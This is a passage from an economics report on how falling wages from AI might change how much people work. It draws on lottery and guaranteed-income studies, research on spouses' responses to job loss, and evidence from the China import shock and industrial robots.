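Gaining and losing income also have different effects on whether people work. About 40 percent of the American response came from people who stopped working. A worker who becomes poorer already has a job, so apart from changing her hours, she can only keep it longer than she had planned, for example by retiring at 67 instead of 65. At first, then, she may change only her hours. Her marginal propensity to earn would be about −0.25 instead of −0.42, and with a compensated elasticity of 0.3, a 10 percent wage cut would shorten her week very slightly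 instead of lengthening it. Over a decade, delayed retirements would bring the response closer to the full −0.42.

There is less direct evidence on losses than on gains. Gelber, Isen and Song studied a reform that gave Americans born in 1917 or later smaller Social Security pensions than those born just before. Golosov and colleagues report that the reform's effect on whether people stopped working was similar in size to their own estimate for lottery winners in their early sixties, which suggests that gains and losses have roughly equal and opposite effects near retirement. Studies of booms and busts in share and house prices disagree, perhaps because busts often come with layoffs, which keep people who want to work longer from doing so.

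Some families don't need to adjust their work. *How Do Households Respond to Income Shocks* (Krueger, Malkov and Perri) used Italian data from 1991 to 2016 and found that when a household's pay changed, its wealth changed a lot and its spending only modestly. Households without a business or real estate adjusted their spending more. Savings can cover a year or two of lower pay, but a family that expects its pay to fall permanently will eventually have to spend less, work more, or both.

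### When wages fall and capital income rises

So far the worker whose wage falls has received nothing in return. But AI could also raise profits, rents and interest, and some of that money might reach her, through shares she owns or through the government. Her hours then depend on both changes:

change in hours = uncompensated elasticity × change in wage + marginal propensity to earn × (extra income / earnings)

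where the changes are percentages and extra income is a percentage of her earnings. Take a household that brings home $60,000 a year from a 40-hour week and loses 10 percent of its wage. The table uses a compensated elasticity of 0.3 and the after-tax income effects from above, −0.42 for the United States and −0.18 for Sweden.

| Extra income per year | Weekly hours, American income effect | Weekly hours, Swedish income effect |
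|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| $6,000 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| $12,000 | 37.1 | 38.1 |

When the extra income exactly replaces the lost pay, the two columns are the same, because only the substitution effect remains. With the American income effect, even $1,700 a year in extra income would be enough to keep the household from working longer.

The money for such compensation could exist. In the second section's case where capital is scarce and AI displaces people thoroughly, output rises by 7.2 percent and labor income falls by 4.3 percent of GDP, so capital income rises by about 11.5 percent of GDP, more than twice what workers lose. Some of this increase would have to replace worn-out equipment, and some would go to foreign investors, but a government could tax part of the rest.

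Without redistribution, total work can fall or rise depending on how many people own the capital. Imagine 100 households like the one above, with $600,000 of new capital income among them. If they share it equally, each gets $6,000 and total work falls by 3 percent. If one household gets everything, it can at most stop working. With the American income effect, the other 99 work 1.2 percent more, so total work rises slightly.

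### The argument that people will become rich enough to stop

In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar expects AI to lower labor force participation among people of prime working age, mainly because many will no longer need a job to live well. He is looking about 50 years ahead and holds everything else fixed.

Chandar argues that most households keep at least one person in work because they could usually afford far less if nobody had a job. For decades, about 90 percent of American households with children have had a working adult, even as the country got richer. People took much of their extra free time by working shorter hours rather than by leaving work entirely. Capital income could change this because it makes people richer without raising their hourly pay. Chandar compares its recipients to the landed aristocrats of the 18th and 19th centuries, who lived on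 rents and had little to gain from a wage. He thinks today's rich, by contrast, work long hours because their hourly pay is so high. If AI raises the returns to capital and many people share in them, either as owners or through public payments, more people could live on that income without working.

The lottery studies and the cash trial support this mechanism. If people responded as American lottery winners did, it would take about an extra $12,000 a year per adult to lower employment by 10 percentage points. The amount is about $28,000 based on the guaranteed-income recipients and about $31,000 based on Swedish lottery winners. These are rough extrapolations, and the first is probably too low, because winners of larger American prizes responded less per dollar. 11.5 percent of American GDP is about $13,000 per adult, before subtracting what people would need to replace lost wages. An AI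 boom on that scale would lower participation noticeably if people shared the gains equally, but most would still work. Chandar's prediction requires a much richer economy, which is plausible over 50 years.

Chandar also expects AI to make goods cheaper, but this would reduce work less than capital income would. If prices halve and pay stays the same, real wages double, and with an elasticity of −0.12, people would work only about 8 percent less. Chandar thinks the income effect will eventually outweigh the substitution effect even if wages rise, as it seems to have done over the past century and a half. He concedes that people might keep working because they enjoy it, because they want ever more expensive things, or because tasks that AI can't do hold back growth. He also expects the transition to be difficult for some workers.

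The argument is weakest on who will receive the capital income. Chandar expects more people to buy capital as its value rises, and says governments should make this easier. But share prices rise as soon as investors expect AI to raise profits, so the price later buyers pay already includes much of the gain. Those who already own shares benefit most, and few low-wage families own many. Chandar acknowledges that inequality could rise sharply even if everyone gets richer.

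### A family without capital or transfers

Participants in the guaranteed-income trial had almost no income from investments, which makes them a good example of the people an AI boom could leave behind. When they were given $1,000 a month, about 4 in 100 stopped working. If AI cut their wages and they received no new income, the reason Chandar gives for people leaving work wouldn't apply to them.

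Longer hours might not help them much either. For the poorest quarter of American lottery winners, the after-tax income effect is about −0.27, which nearly cancels a compensated elasticity of 0.3. Such a family would hardly change its hours after a 10 percent wage cut, so it would have about 10 percent less to spend. If rent and food already took most of its pay, it would have to work longer, as the person with only $100 of other income did in the first section.

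The government could change this family's decision in either direction. As Chandar points out, a large payment reserved for people who work 40 hours a week would keep many of them at work. An unconditional payment would let some stop working, and a benefit that people lose when they take a job would give them another reason to stop.

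## Do partners and other family members work more when a wage falls?

For most married people, the largest income they don't earn themselves is their partner's pay. If a couple pools its money, a cut in one partner's wage leaves the other with less income to draw on and should lead the other to work more (the added worker effect). The cut also has effects beyond income, because partners share their time. A husband who works less after a pay cut might look after the children, which frees his wife to work, or she might want to work less so she can be at home when he is.

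### One pay cut or two

Suppose a wife earns $1,000 a week and her husband is at home with their child. He could take a part-time job that pays $400 a week, but child care would cost $150. An extra dollar matters more to a poorer family, so suppose he takes the job if it raises the family's income by at least 26 percent.

| | Income with him at home | Added by his job, after child care | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
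| Before any pay cut | $1,000 | $250 | 25% |
| Only her wage falls by 10% | $900 | $250 | 28% |
| Both wages fall by 10% | $900 | $210 | 23% |

He goes to work only if her wage alone falls. If both wages fall, he has less reason to work than he had at the start, because he would earn less while child care still costs the same. If child care also became 10 percent cheaper, the gain would be 25 percent again and he would still stay at home.

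The result depends on how badly the family needs the money. The worker in the first section who lengthened her week after a pay cut had a stronger income effect (η = −1.67). With that income effect, the man's job would become 17 percent more valuable to the family if only his partner's wage fell, and about 1 percent more valuable if both wages fell.

### What wives did after their husbands lost their jobs

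Early studies compared wives' employment with men's across cities and over time. In 1985 the economist Shelly Lundberg instead tracked when husbands and wives moved in and out of work, and found a small added worker effect. This approach can still mislead, because men who lose their jobs may be married to women who change jobs often anyway. *Reexamining the Added Worker Effect* (Spletzer 1997) found that such differences between families could account for up to 75 percent of the effect in the raw data, though a significant effect remained.

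Plant closures and mass layoffs offer a cleaner test because they happen regardless of what workers' wives were planning. *Job Displacement, Family Dynamics, and Spousal Labor Supply* (Halla, Schmieder and Weber, 2020) compares about 48,000 Austrian couples in which the husband lost his job this way between 1990 and 2007 with similar couples whose husbands worked at firms without such events. Over the next five years, the husbands who lost their jobs earned 24 percent less. Their wives' employment rose by 1 percentage point, and the wives' earnings rose by about 2 percent. If a wife earned a third as much as her husband, her extra pay would replace about 3 percent of his loss.

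All of the increase came from wives who had been out of work. The half who already had jobs, often part-time ones, didn't increase their earnings.

American wives have responded more. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics has followed the same families since 1968. In its data up to 1992, wives worked about 108 more hours a year, an increase of 11 percent, after their husbands lost a job. The husbands' earnings stayed nearly 20 percent lower in the long run, and the wives' extra work replaced over a quarter of the lost earnings. Wives whose husbands found new work at the same or better pay showed no significant change. Only 60 percent of the husbands reported any unemployment around the time they lost the job, so older studies that looked only at wives of unemployed men missed many families that had become poorer.

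### When the husband keeps his job but earns less

*Consumption Inequality and Family Labor Supply* (Blundell, Pistaferri and Saporta-Eksten, 2016) used the same survey for 1999 to 2009 to study wage changes rather than job losses. The husbands were 30 to 57 years old and always employed. It separated lasting wage changes from temporary ones and estimated how each partner's hours and the family's spending responded. The first two rows of the table apply the paper's elasticities for lasting changes to couples in which both partners work, and the third row adds them.

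| Lasting 10% wage cut | Husband's hours | Wife's hours |
|---|---|---|
| His wage only | +0.8% | +7.5% |
| Her wage only | +2.2% | −4.2% |
| Both wages | +3.0% | +3.3% |

When both partners' wages fall, the wife increases her hours less than half as much as when only her husband's wage falls, but both partners still work about 3 percent longer. By this estimate, a general pay cut would lead two-earner couples to work more, and by a larger amount than most of the studies in the previous two sections suggest. The extra hours would replace about 31 percent of the couple's lost earnings, compared with 39 percent when only the husband's wage falls.

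The third row requires some caution. Few of the couples in these data had lived through a lasting cut to both wages, because lasting changes in husbands' and wives' wages were almost unrelated (a correlation of about 0.08). The row also leaves out the further fall in wages that a general rise in hours worked would cause.

Blundell and colleagues also calculated how families limited the fall in their spending after a lasting 10 percent cut in the husband's wage. He accounts for 71 percent of the typical couple's earning power, so spending would fall by 7.1 percent if nothing else changed. Taxes and benefits reduce the fall to 6.3 percent, and changes in his hours reduce it to 5.8 percent. His wife's extra work brings it down to 3.9 percent, and savings bring it to 3.2 percent. Changes in how much the couple work account for 63 percent of the total reduction. When the wife's wage falls instead,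 her husband's hours change little and savings matter more.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The results on whether wives start working differ less than they first appear to. In Austria, a 10 percent fall in the husband's earnings raised wives' employment by about 0.4 percentage points. Blundell and colleagues estimate 1.7 points for a lasting 10 percent wage cut, but their error range runs from roughly zero to 3.4, which includes the Austrian figure. The results differ more for wives who already work, whose hours rose considerably in the American estimates but did not change in Austria.

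One reason is that a husband who loses his job spends more time at home, and couples seem to like having time off together. In the American estimates, a temporary 10 percent fall in the husband's take-home wage leads his wife to work about 3 percent less, while a lasting one leads her to work nearly 8 percent more. A couple who expect him to find a similar job soon may treat his unemployment as a temporary loss, especially while benefits and savings cover the bills. Austrian unemployment insurance replaces around 55 percent of a worker's previous take-home pay, but a man who keeps his job at a lower wage doesn't receive it.

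A man's job loss can also make it harder for his wife to work. *In Sickness and in Health* (2025) reports about 11 additional deaths for every 1,000 men who lost their jobs, and 40 percent of those deaths were among their wives. Since some wives died, others probably became too ill to take on more work. A wage cut might also harm a family's health, but there is no reason to assume it would do as much harm as a job loss.

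Layoffs often happen where jobs are scarce. In Austria, Halla and colleagues found that wives worked more after their husbands were laid off if the local labor market was good, but found no clear response in districts with above-average male unemployment. Studies of individual wage cuts are a good guide if AI lowers pay and leaves jobs plentiful, but the results from the high-unemployment districts are a better guide if employers stop hiring.

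### The wives of low-wage men

Between 1969 and 1989, the earnings of low-wage American men fell while married women's employment rose quickly. Many people concluded that wives had gone to work because their husbands' pay no longer supported a family.

Juhn and Murphy (1997), in *Wage Inequality and Family Labor Supply*, grouped couples by the husband's hourly wage to test whether lower pay for husbands was sending wives to work. If it was, employment should have risen fastest among the wives of the men whose pay fell most. They predicted each group's increase by taking the growth in wives' employment during the 1960s and adding 0.4 percentage points for every $1,000 by which husbands' earnings growth had slowed. They estimated the 0.4 figure by comparing wives whose husbands earned different amounts.

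| Husband's wage group | Change in his yearly earnings, 1969–89 | Predicted rise in wives' employment, points per decade | Actual rise, points per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −29% | 13.5 | 8.3 |
| Middle fifth | −1% | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Highest fifth | +19% | 13.2 | 16.0 |

This pattern is the opposite of what the added worker effect predicts. Wives of the lowest-paid men had entered work faster in the 1960s, at 11.7 percentage points per decade, when their husbands' earnings were rising by about 42 percent. For all couples together, the predicted increase of 13.8 points is close to the actual 13.3, so the theory seems to work if you look only at national averages.

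One possible explanation is that wives' own prospects changed at the same time. Hourly pay rose by about 38 percent for working wives of the best-paid tenth of men and by 21 percent for working wives of the worst-paid tenth. Juhn and Murphy suggest this explanation, but they estimate that the rise in women's wages accounts for at most 7 percent of the increase in women's employment. Better careers, which hourly pay doesn't fully capture, may have mattered more.

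So the test is consistent with wives working more because of their husbands' losses. Juhn and Murphy estimate that those losses account for 2.8 points of the 16.3-point rise among wives of the lowest-paid men. Other, much larger influences were drawing women into work, especially women with well-paid husbands. Later events fit an income effect better. When the growth in married women's participation stalled in the 1990s, it slowed most among wives of highly educated, high-income men, whose pay was rising fast.

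The 1970s and 1980s are a poor precedent for AI in one respect. Women's wages were rising then, even in the poorest group, which helped bring wives into work. If AI lowers pay for office work, many women's wages will fall along with their husbands', which will weaken or reverse that incentive to work.

### How many partners could still start work

In 1969, the wives in Juhn and Murphy's data had jobs for 39 percent of the year on average. By the 2000s, about 80 percent of the wives in Blundell and colleagues' survey worked. The 1.7-point estimate from that survey means that about 8 percent of the wives without jobs would start work after a lasting 10 percent cut in their husbands' wages. If the same share of non-working wives had responded in 1969, wives' employment would have risen by about 5 percentage points. The 1969 response may have been even larger, since the women who remain at home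 today have stayed there through decades of improving job opportunities.

Wives who start work also tend to earn little at first. In that survey they averaged $13,572 a year, compared with $32,988 for all working wives. In families where only the husband works, he earns about $77,000, so a 10 percent pay cut costs the family about $7,700. The wives' new jobs bring in an average of $1,140 per family, or 15 percent of the loss. Most of the protection in two-earner societies therefore has to come from partners who already work and can find more hours.

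### Child care and benefit rules

Austrian mothers whose youngest child was between 3 and 15 responded most to their husbands' job loss. Many of these mothers were already planning to return to work and may just have returned sooner. Mothers of younger children didn't respond. In 1995 only about 3 percent of Austrian communities had a nursery for children under 3, although these were mostly in larger towns, and unemployed fathers rarely took over the child care. Attitudes may also have played a part, since 37 percent of Austrians strongly agreed that a young child is likely to suffer if the mother works, compared with 10 percent of Americans.

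Families that can buy child care can adjust how much they use when a wage changes. *Income Shocks and their Transmission into Consumption* (2024), a review of research on how families cope with lost income, describes a model in which this gives them additional protection. But as the couple in the example found, a fixed child care bill discourages work more when wages are low, so a government that wanted second earners to start working after a general pay cut might have to subsidize child care.

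Benefits can discourage a partner's work even more directly. Once an Austrian's regular unemployment benefit runs out, he can claim assistance that falls by one euro for each euro of other family income. If he receives €800 a month and his wife takes a job that pays €800, the family gains nothing. *Added and Discouraged Workers in the Late 1930s* (Finegan and Margo, 1993) found a similar pattern in the Great Depression. Public relief jobs went to families in need, so a man could lose his if his wife found work. Wives of men with these jobs were far less likely to be in the labor force than wives of unemployed men, and the difference was large enough to hide the added worker effect in national figures.

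Benefits for low-paid workers also reduce the need for extra work. Blundell and colleagues estimate that taxes and benefits provide 71 percent of the protection against a cut in the husband's wage among families poor enough to qualify for food stamps. The couple's own work provides most of the rest, and savings provide almost none.

### Grown children and older couples

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wives, but AI could also change what other family members do. A student whose parents earn less may have to take a job or leave college early. But if AI lowers starting pay too, she gives up less by staying. If entry-level pay falls from $600 to $540 a week, for example, a year of full-time study costs her about $3,000 less in missed wages. Her choice may depend mainly on whether her parents can still help with tuition.

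Couples near retirement have less reason to make up for a pay cut by working more, because they have fewer years of wages left to lose. Blundell and colleagues estimate that savings and other assets make up about 15 percent of the average couple's remaining lifetime resources, but over 35 percent after age 55. A lasting 10 percent cut in both partners' wages would therefore lower those resources by about 8.5 percent for the average couple and by less than 6.5 percent for the older one. The older couple may decide that work no longer pays well enough, and if they like to spend their free time together, one partner's retirement could lead the other to retire sooner. But couples differ greatly from these averages. Some in their mid-fifties have no savings or are in debt, and they may have to postpone retirement if they can keep their jobs.

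## What did workers do in places hit by Chinese imports or industrial robots?

Most of the studies so far followed people whose own pay or income changed while the wider economy stayed much the same. AI could instead reduce demand for many kinds of work in the same place at once. Chinese imports did this to American factory towns after 2000 by taking over many of their markets. Employment there fell far more than estimates from tax changes would predict, given how little wages fell. Most of the people who stopped working probably lost their jobs and didn't find new ones, rather than turning down lower pay.

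### How economists measured the China shock

In 1991 China supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods that countries exported. By 2015 its share was 17.6 percent, with most of the growth coming after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Economists call this surge the China shock. China's share of American manufacturing imports then leveled off, at 23.4 percent in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018. According to Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025), the shock eliminated 1.5 to 2 million American manufacturing jobs in seven years. That number is modest for the country as a whole, but the losses were concentrated in places like Hickory, North Carolina, where 43 percent of working-age people had a manufacturing job in 2000.

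Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, compare 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labor market. They calculate how exposed each zone was:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × rise in Chinese imports as a share of the US market for its products)

If a tenth of a zone's workers make furniture, and Chinese imports grow over a decade by an amount equal to 20 percent of the American furniture market, furniture adds 2 points to the zone's exposure. Exposure averaged 0.89 points per decade between 2000 and 2012. It was 0.51 for a zone at the 25th percentile and 1.17 for one at the 75th.

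Imports can also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with China. When Americans buy more houses, they buy more furniture from both Hickory and China, which would make imports look less harmful than they are. The researchers therefore predict each industry's imports from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, where American house buyers have little influence. Economists call this prediction an instrument. The results would still be misleading if something else, such as a new machine, shrank the same industries in all these countries at once. The researchers also adjust for how much manufacturing each zone had, so they mostly compare factory towns that made different products.

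### Employment nine years after the shock leveled off

The table shows how employment changed for each point of exposure, in percentage points of the working-age population. The first column counts jobs, so a person with two jobs appears twice. The second counts each employed person once.

| Employment in | Job counts, 2001–2019 | Household surveys, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −1.79 | −1.67 |
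| All other sectors | +0.05 | +0.43 |
| Total | −1.74 | −1.23 |

Nine years after Chinese competition stopped intensifying, total employment was still down by 97 or 74 percent of the loss in manufacturing employment, depending on the data source. That seems long enough for people to find other work or move, but neither source shows a statistically significant gain in employment in other sectors.

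Multiplying the manufacturing figures by the average exposure gives a fall of 1.5 or 1.6 percentage points, more than half of the actual decline in the share of Americans who work in manufacturing. This calculation assumes that zones with no exposure lost no manufacturing jobs to Chinese competition. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the paper, separates the shock's share of the national decline from the damage to the worst-hit communities, which doesn't depend on that share.

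The lasting job losses were mostly in zones where few people had college degrees. In those zones, each point of exposure lowered total employment by 2.47 points and manufacturing employment by 1.74, so other local employers must have cut jobs too. Shops and restaurants probably lost customers when the factories closed. Yet the working-age population didn't shrink. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually rose with exposure, but partly because people left, with each point of exposure reducing the working-age population by about 9 percent.

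The North Carolina zones of Hickory and Raleigh-Cary illustrate the two types. Both were among the most exposed in the country. In Hickory, 16 percent of working-age people had a degree, compared with 34 percent in Raleigh-Cary. Only 17 percent in Raleigh-Cary worked in manufacturing.

### New jobs, but for other people

In 2019, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors reported that employment outside manufacturing had grown more in exposed zones. Autor and colleagues didn't find this in their own data, but they confirmed the Bloom team's finding that job losses lasted in places where few people had degrees, while places with many graduates eventually gained more jobs than they had lost.

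Newer data support Bloom's finding on the number of jobs. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses earnings records covering nearly all private employees in 43 states. It compares a zone with average exposure to one that is a standard deviation more exposed, and expresses the extra jobs gained or lost as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000.

| Employment in | By 2010 | By 2019 |
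|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other sectors | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | −0.3 | +2.1 |

Exposed zones therefore ended up gaining more jobs than other zones. However, the share of working-age residents with a job was still lower, by 1.4 points in 2010 and slightly more than 1 point in 2019. This is possible because the population also grew. Suppose a zone has 100 working-age people, 75 of them with jobs. If it gains 2 jobs and 4 people, 77 out of 104 work, and the employment rate falls from 75 to 74 percent.

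The new jobs mostly went to people who hadn't worked in the factories. College graduates accounted for more than 95 percent of the net gain in jobs, and women for nearly three-quarters. Many of the new workers were children in 2000 or came from abroad. More than half of the gross gains were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels.

Factory workers in these places were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or to take lower-paid jobs outside manufacturing, and less likely to find work in another commuting zone. Their losses don't show up in the number of jobs in these places, which had recovered by 2019.

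The two papers report different population changes. In 2021, Autor and colleagues found that the population of exposed zones fell slightly, though this might be due to chance, and that it fell clearly only among people aged 25 to 39. In 2025, Autor and colleagues found that the working-age population grew by 3 to 5 percent, depending on whether they adjusted for earlier population patterns. The 2021 estimates adjust for more differences between zones, such as their shares of graduates and immigrants, which may explain part of the gap. But neither paper finds the large exodus that economists once expected.

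Immigrants were more willing to move than people born in the United States. In *Trading Places*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2024) find that the number of immigrants in exposed zones fell by a larger proportion than the number of US-born people. But this did little to relieve those zones, partly because most immigrants had arrived in the country after its manufacturing regions had matured.

### Unemployment, participation, hours and pay

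A lower employment rate can mean that more people are looking for work or that more have left the labor force. Kim and Vogel (2018), in *Trade and inequality across local labor markets*, separate these responses for the years 1990 to 2007. They start from an identity:

income per person = hourly wage × hours per worker × share of the labor force with a job × participation rate

Income is the product of the four terms, so its percentage change is approximately the sum of theirs. The table shows the changes for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, relative to a zone with no increase. Kim and Vogel calculate each group's exposure from the industries in which its members earned their pay.

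| | Without a college education | With a college education |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | −0.28% | −0.29% |
| Hours per worker | +0.07% | −0.07% |
| Share of labor force with a job | −0.38% | −0.03% |
| Participation rate | −0.69% | −0.04% |
| Income per person | −1.29% | −0.42% |

Among people without a college education, leaving the labor force accounts for 54 percent of the lost income and unemployment for 30 percent. The estimate of how much their wages fell is imprecise, and the true effect might be zero. College-educated workers mostly kept their jobs but took lower pay, and the lower pay accounts for 68 percent of their lost income.

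There is no sign that people worked longer to make up for lower pay. The small rise in hours among less-educated workers is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and may come from the survey's design, which records whether people have a job now but how many hours they worked last year. Someone who has just lost a job therefore adds hours to the total without counting as a worker, which inflates hours per worker. When Kim and Vogel correct for this, hours per worker fall in both groups, and shorter hours account for about 18 percent of the lost income overall. Some people may have wanted more hours than their employers offered, as in the Austrian districts where wives didn't find more work after their husbands' layoffs.

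The extra unemployment in exposed zones peaked around 2011 and had nearly disappeared by 2017, even though the employment rate was still low. By then, almost all of the shortfall in employment consisted of people outside the labor force.

Government payments replaced only part of the income people lost. By the 2021 estimates, income per person grew by about 1.8 percent less between 2000 and 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, while transfers per person grew by about 2.7 percent more. If transfers make up a sixth of income, the extra payments were worth about 0.4 percent of income, or a fifth of what residents would otherwise have lost.

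Most of the increase came from Social Security and Medicare, while payments from programs for poor families hardly changed. Autor and colleagues take this as evidence that the payments helped people retire or leave work with a disability. That probably explains part of the increase, but in 2025 they and other colleagues also found that the population over 65 grew faster in exposed zones, so some of the additional money may simply have gone to additional retirees.

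### Did people turn down lower pay, or were there no jobs?

If people left work because pay fell, their response should match other estimates of labor supply. Kim and Vogel build a model in which workers choose how much to work, and calculate the labor supply elasticity that would explain their results. For college-educated workers it is 0.37, in line with other research. For everyone else it is 2.16, far higher than the 0.6 or so that other economists use for hours and participation combined. With the lower value, workers' choices explain only about a quarter of the fall in work among less-educated people. Kim and Vogel suspect that there were too few jobs for those who wanted one.

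The estimates for participation alone also suggest that workers choosing to leave work because of lower wages explains only a small part of the decline. With the elasticity of 0.25 from the tax studies, a 0.28 percent wage cut lowers employment by 0.07 percent, a tenth of the fall in participation that Kim and Vogel find. Wages would have had to fall by about 2.8 percent for workers' choices to explain all of it.

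Wages may have fallen by more than the average suggests. If low-paid workers are the first to lose their jobs, the average wage of those who remain rises even if nobody gets a raise. A laid-off furniture worker may also face a much larger pay cut than the average worker in town. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid more than the average for similar workers, compared with 39 percent of workers outside manufacturing. Someone who earned $25 an hour in a factory might find only a restaurant job at $17.50 and decide not to work.

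This probably still isn't enough to explain the fall in participation. Suppose that for each $1,000 of imports, 2 out of every 100 less-educated workers lose their jobs, and that the best new job any of them can find pays 30 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.25, about 8 percent of those who lost their jobs would turn the new one down. That is 0.15 out of every 100 less-educated workers, or roughly a fifth of the fall in participation. The elasticity would have to be greater than 1 to explain the whole fall. Some groups may come close to that, such as workers in their early sixties who can claim a pension, but the workforce as a whole is very unlikely to.

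Slow wage adjustment better explains the first few years. Employers who need fewer workers but don't cut pay will lay some off, and people willing to work for less can't get an offer. At the baseline speed in Korinek and colleagues' AI model, the gap between actual and market-clearing wages would almost close within nine years. Even if only a tenth of the remaining gap closed each year, about 60 percent would be gone by then. Slow wage adjustment therefore has trouble explaining why employment was still so low in 2019.

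The employment rate may have stayed low partly because leaving work is hard to reverse. A 58-year-old machinist who goes on disability benefits or retires early is unlikely to return when a warehouse opens in town. But anyone over 45 in 2000 had passed 64 by 2019 and no longer counted toward the working-age employment rate, so early retirement among the original factory workers can't explain the full two decades. Younger people must also have been working less than similar people elsewhere, either because employers still wanted too few of them or because the available jobs paid too little. Weak demand for workers fits the zones where other employers also cut jobs.

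In the model in *Trade Shocks and Labor Market Adjustment* (Kim and Vogel, 2021), falling prices in an industry lower its workers' wages and participation and raise their unemployment at the same time. Lower participation is therefore compatible with either low pay or a shortage of jobs as the explanation. The size of the wage cut is the most useful clue. Since it was small, a shortage of jobs is the more likely reason for most people who stopped working, though low pay may have become more important later.

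### What robots did to jobs and wages

Industrial robots reduced demand for factory work without any foreign competition. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared commuting zones between 1990 and 2007 in much the same way, using robot adoption by industry in European countries as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a zone by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, relative to other zones.

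Those numbers overstate the effect on the country as a whole. Robots make cars and appliances cheaper for everyone, and people in other zones spend what they save, which creates jobs. Accounting for these effects, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If 60 percent of people have jobs, that is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot.

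Robots lowered wages more, relative to employment, than Chinese competition did. With the same employment rate, the local figures imply that employment fell by about 0.8 percent for each 1 percent fall in the wage, compared with almost 4 percent for less-educated workers in Kim and Vogel's results. But 0.8 is about three times what the tax studies suggest for participation, so many of the people who stopped working because of robots probably didn't choose to either. Lerch (2020), in *Robots and Nonparticipation in the US*, finds that they mostly left the labor force instead of remaining unemployed, which also happened in the places hit by Chinese imports.

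### What regional comparisons can't reveal about AI

Like the comparisons between occupations in the second section, comparisons between places miss any effect that is the same everywhere. If AI lowered employment by 3 percentage points in every commuting zone, the comparison would show no effect. Comparisons between places can also overstate the national effect. For robots, the national effect was about half the local one because people elsewhere gained from lower prices.

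The comparison also assumes that a factory closure in one zone doesn't affect other zones. Autor and colleagues tested this by adding other zones' exposure to their estimates, with more weight on large and nearby zones. The effects of this added exposure were small and imprecise. That is reassuring for the China shock, but AI services can reach every office in the country at the same time, so there may be no unaffected zone to compare with.

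Few laid-off workers in Hickory moved to places where employers were hiring, so losing that option might not matter much for people like them. It matters more for graduates, who are more likely to move. Suppose a zone has 100 working-age people, 75 of them with jobs. If 4 jobs disappear and 6 people move away, 71 of the remaining 94 have jobs, and the employment rate is still about 75 percent. If the 6 stay because they have nowhere better to go, the rate falls to 71 percent. Educated places may therefore have seemed resilient partly because residents could leave for jobs elsewhere, and AI could remove that option.

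Outside help might also be harder to get. Taxpayers in unaffected regions paid for much of the Social Security and Medicare that went to exposed zones. If pay fell everywhere, payroll tax revenue would fall just as more people wanted to retire.

Exposed workers also had less schooling than the accountants and programmers whose pay AI could lower. A closer comparison in this respect is the wave of imports between 1975 and 1985, when Japanese cars and other durable goods competed with products from American regions that had relatively high incomes, many graduates and many patents. Autor and colleagues cite research that found no effect of this competition on local employment rates. Better-paid workers are also more likely to have savings, which would let them search longer for a good job or retire early, but none of these studies separates people by wealth.

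The college-educated workers in Kim and Vogel's results are probably the best guide in this evidence to what office workers will do. Most of them kept their jobs and accepted lower pay. The early AI studies look similar. Azar and colleagues find falling pay in exposed occupations and no detectable change in employment. If this continues, ordinary labor supply elasticities will matter more for accountants than they did for furniture workers, because most accountants will still have a job and can work more or less. The comparison is imperfect because graduates in the 2000s could move into other office work, which was growing then. AI may now take over that work too.

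## Did falling pay drive American men out of the labor force?

Less-educated American men were leaving the labor force decades before Chinese imports arrived. Their pay stagnated or fell for much of that time, and they did less and less paid work, the opposite of what we would expect if poorer people generally worked more. Falling pay probably explains much of the decline in work in the 1970s and 1980s, but less of the decline before and since.

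### How many men left, and when

In the 1950s, 2.9 percent of men aged 25 to 54 neither had a job nor looked for one. *Pulled Out or Pushed Out?* (Bengali, Daly and colleagues, 2025) puts the share at 10.9 percent in 2023, and it has barely changed since. In 2025 it was 10.6 percent, or 6.9 million men, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *What's really going on with men and work?* reports that 87 percent of men in this age group had a job in April 2026, about the same as in 2025.

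News reports often give much lower figures because they include older men, many of whom have retired. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 67 percent of men aged 16 and over were in the labor force in April, down from 73.5 percent two decades earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* gives a rate of 69.7 percent for men aged 20 and over in October 2026. The American Institute for Boys and Men calculates that aging accounts for 5 of the 7 percentage points by which men's overall participation fell between 2000 and 2025. Among prime-age men, participation fell only 3 points, from 92 to 89 percent.

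Since 1976, participation has fallen by about 8 percentage points among prime-age men with a high school education or less, 6 points among those with some college, and 3 points among college graduates. By 2023, about 16 percent of the least-educated group were outside the labor force, compared with 6 percent of college graduates.

The decline has also come in stages. The Economic Policy Institute's *Men's labor force participation fell when the economy was weaker* shows prime-age men's participation falling by about 0.2 percentage points a year from 1979 to 1995 and again from 2000 to 2014, when unemployment averaged between 6.5 and 7 percent. It held steady in the late 1990s and rose by 0.1 percentage points a year from 2014 to 2024, when unemployment averaged less than 5 percent.

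### Can a supply curve explain it?

Juhn (1992), in *Decline of Male Labor Market Participation*, used CPS data from 1967 to 1987 to test whether men worked less because their wages had fallen. She compared how much men at different wages worked at a given time to estimate a curve linking wages to employment. Men without jobs have no recorded wage, so she used the pay of similar men who worked to estimate what they could have earned. She then used the curve to predict how each group's employment would change with its real wage, and compared the predictions with what actually happened.

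The numbers in this table are invented, but they show how the method works.

| Hourly wage | Share of men with a job |
|---|---|
| $12 | 82% |
| $16 | 89% |
| $24 | 94% |
| $32 | 95% |

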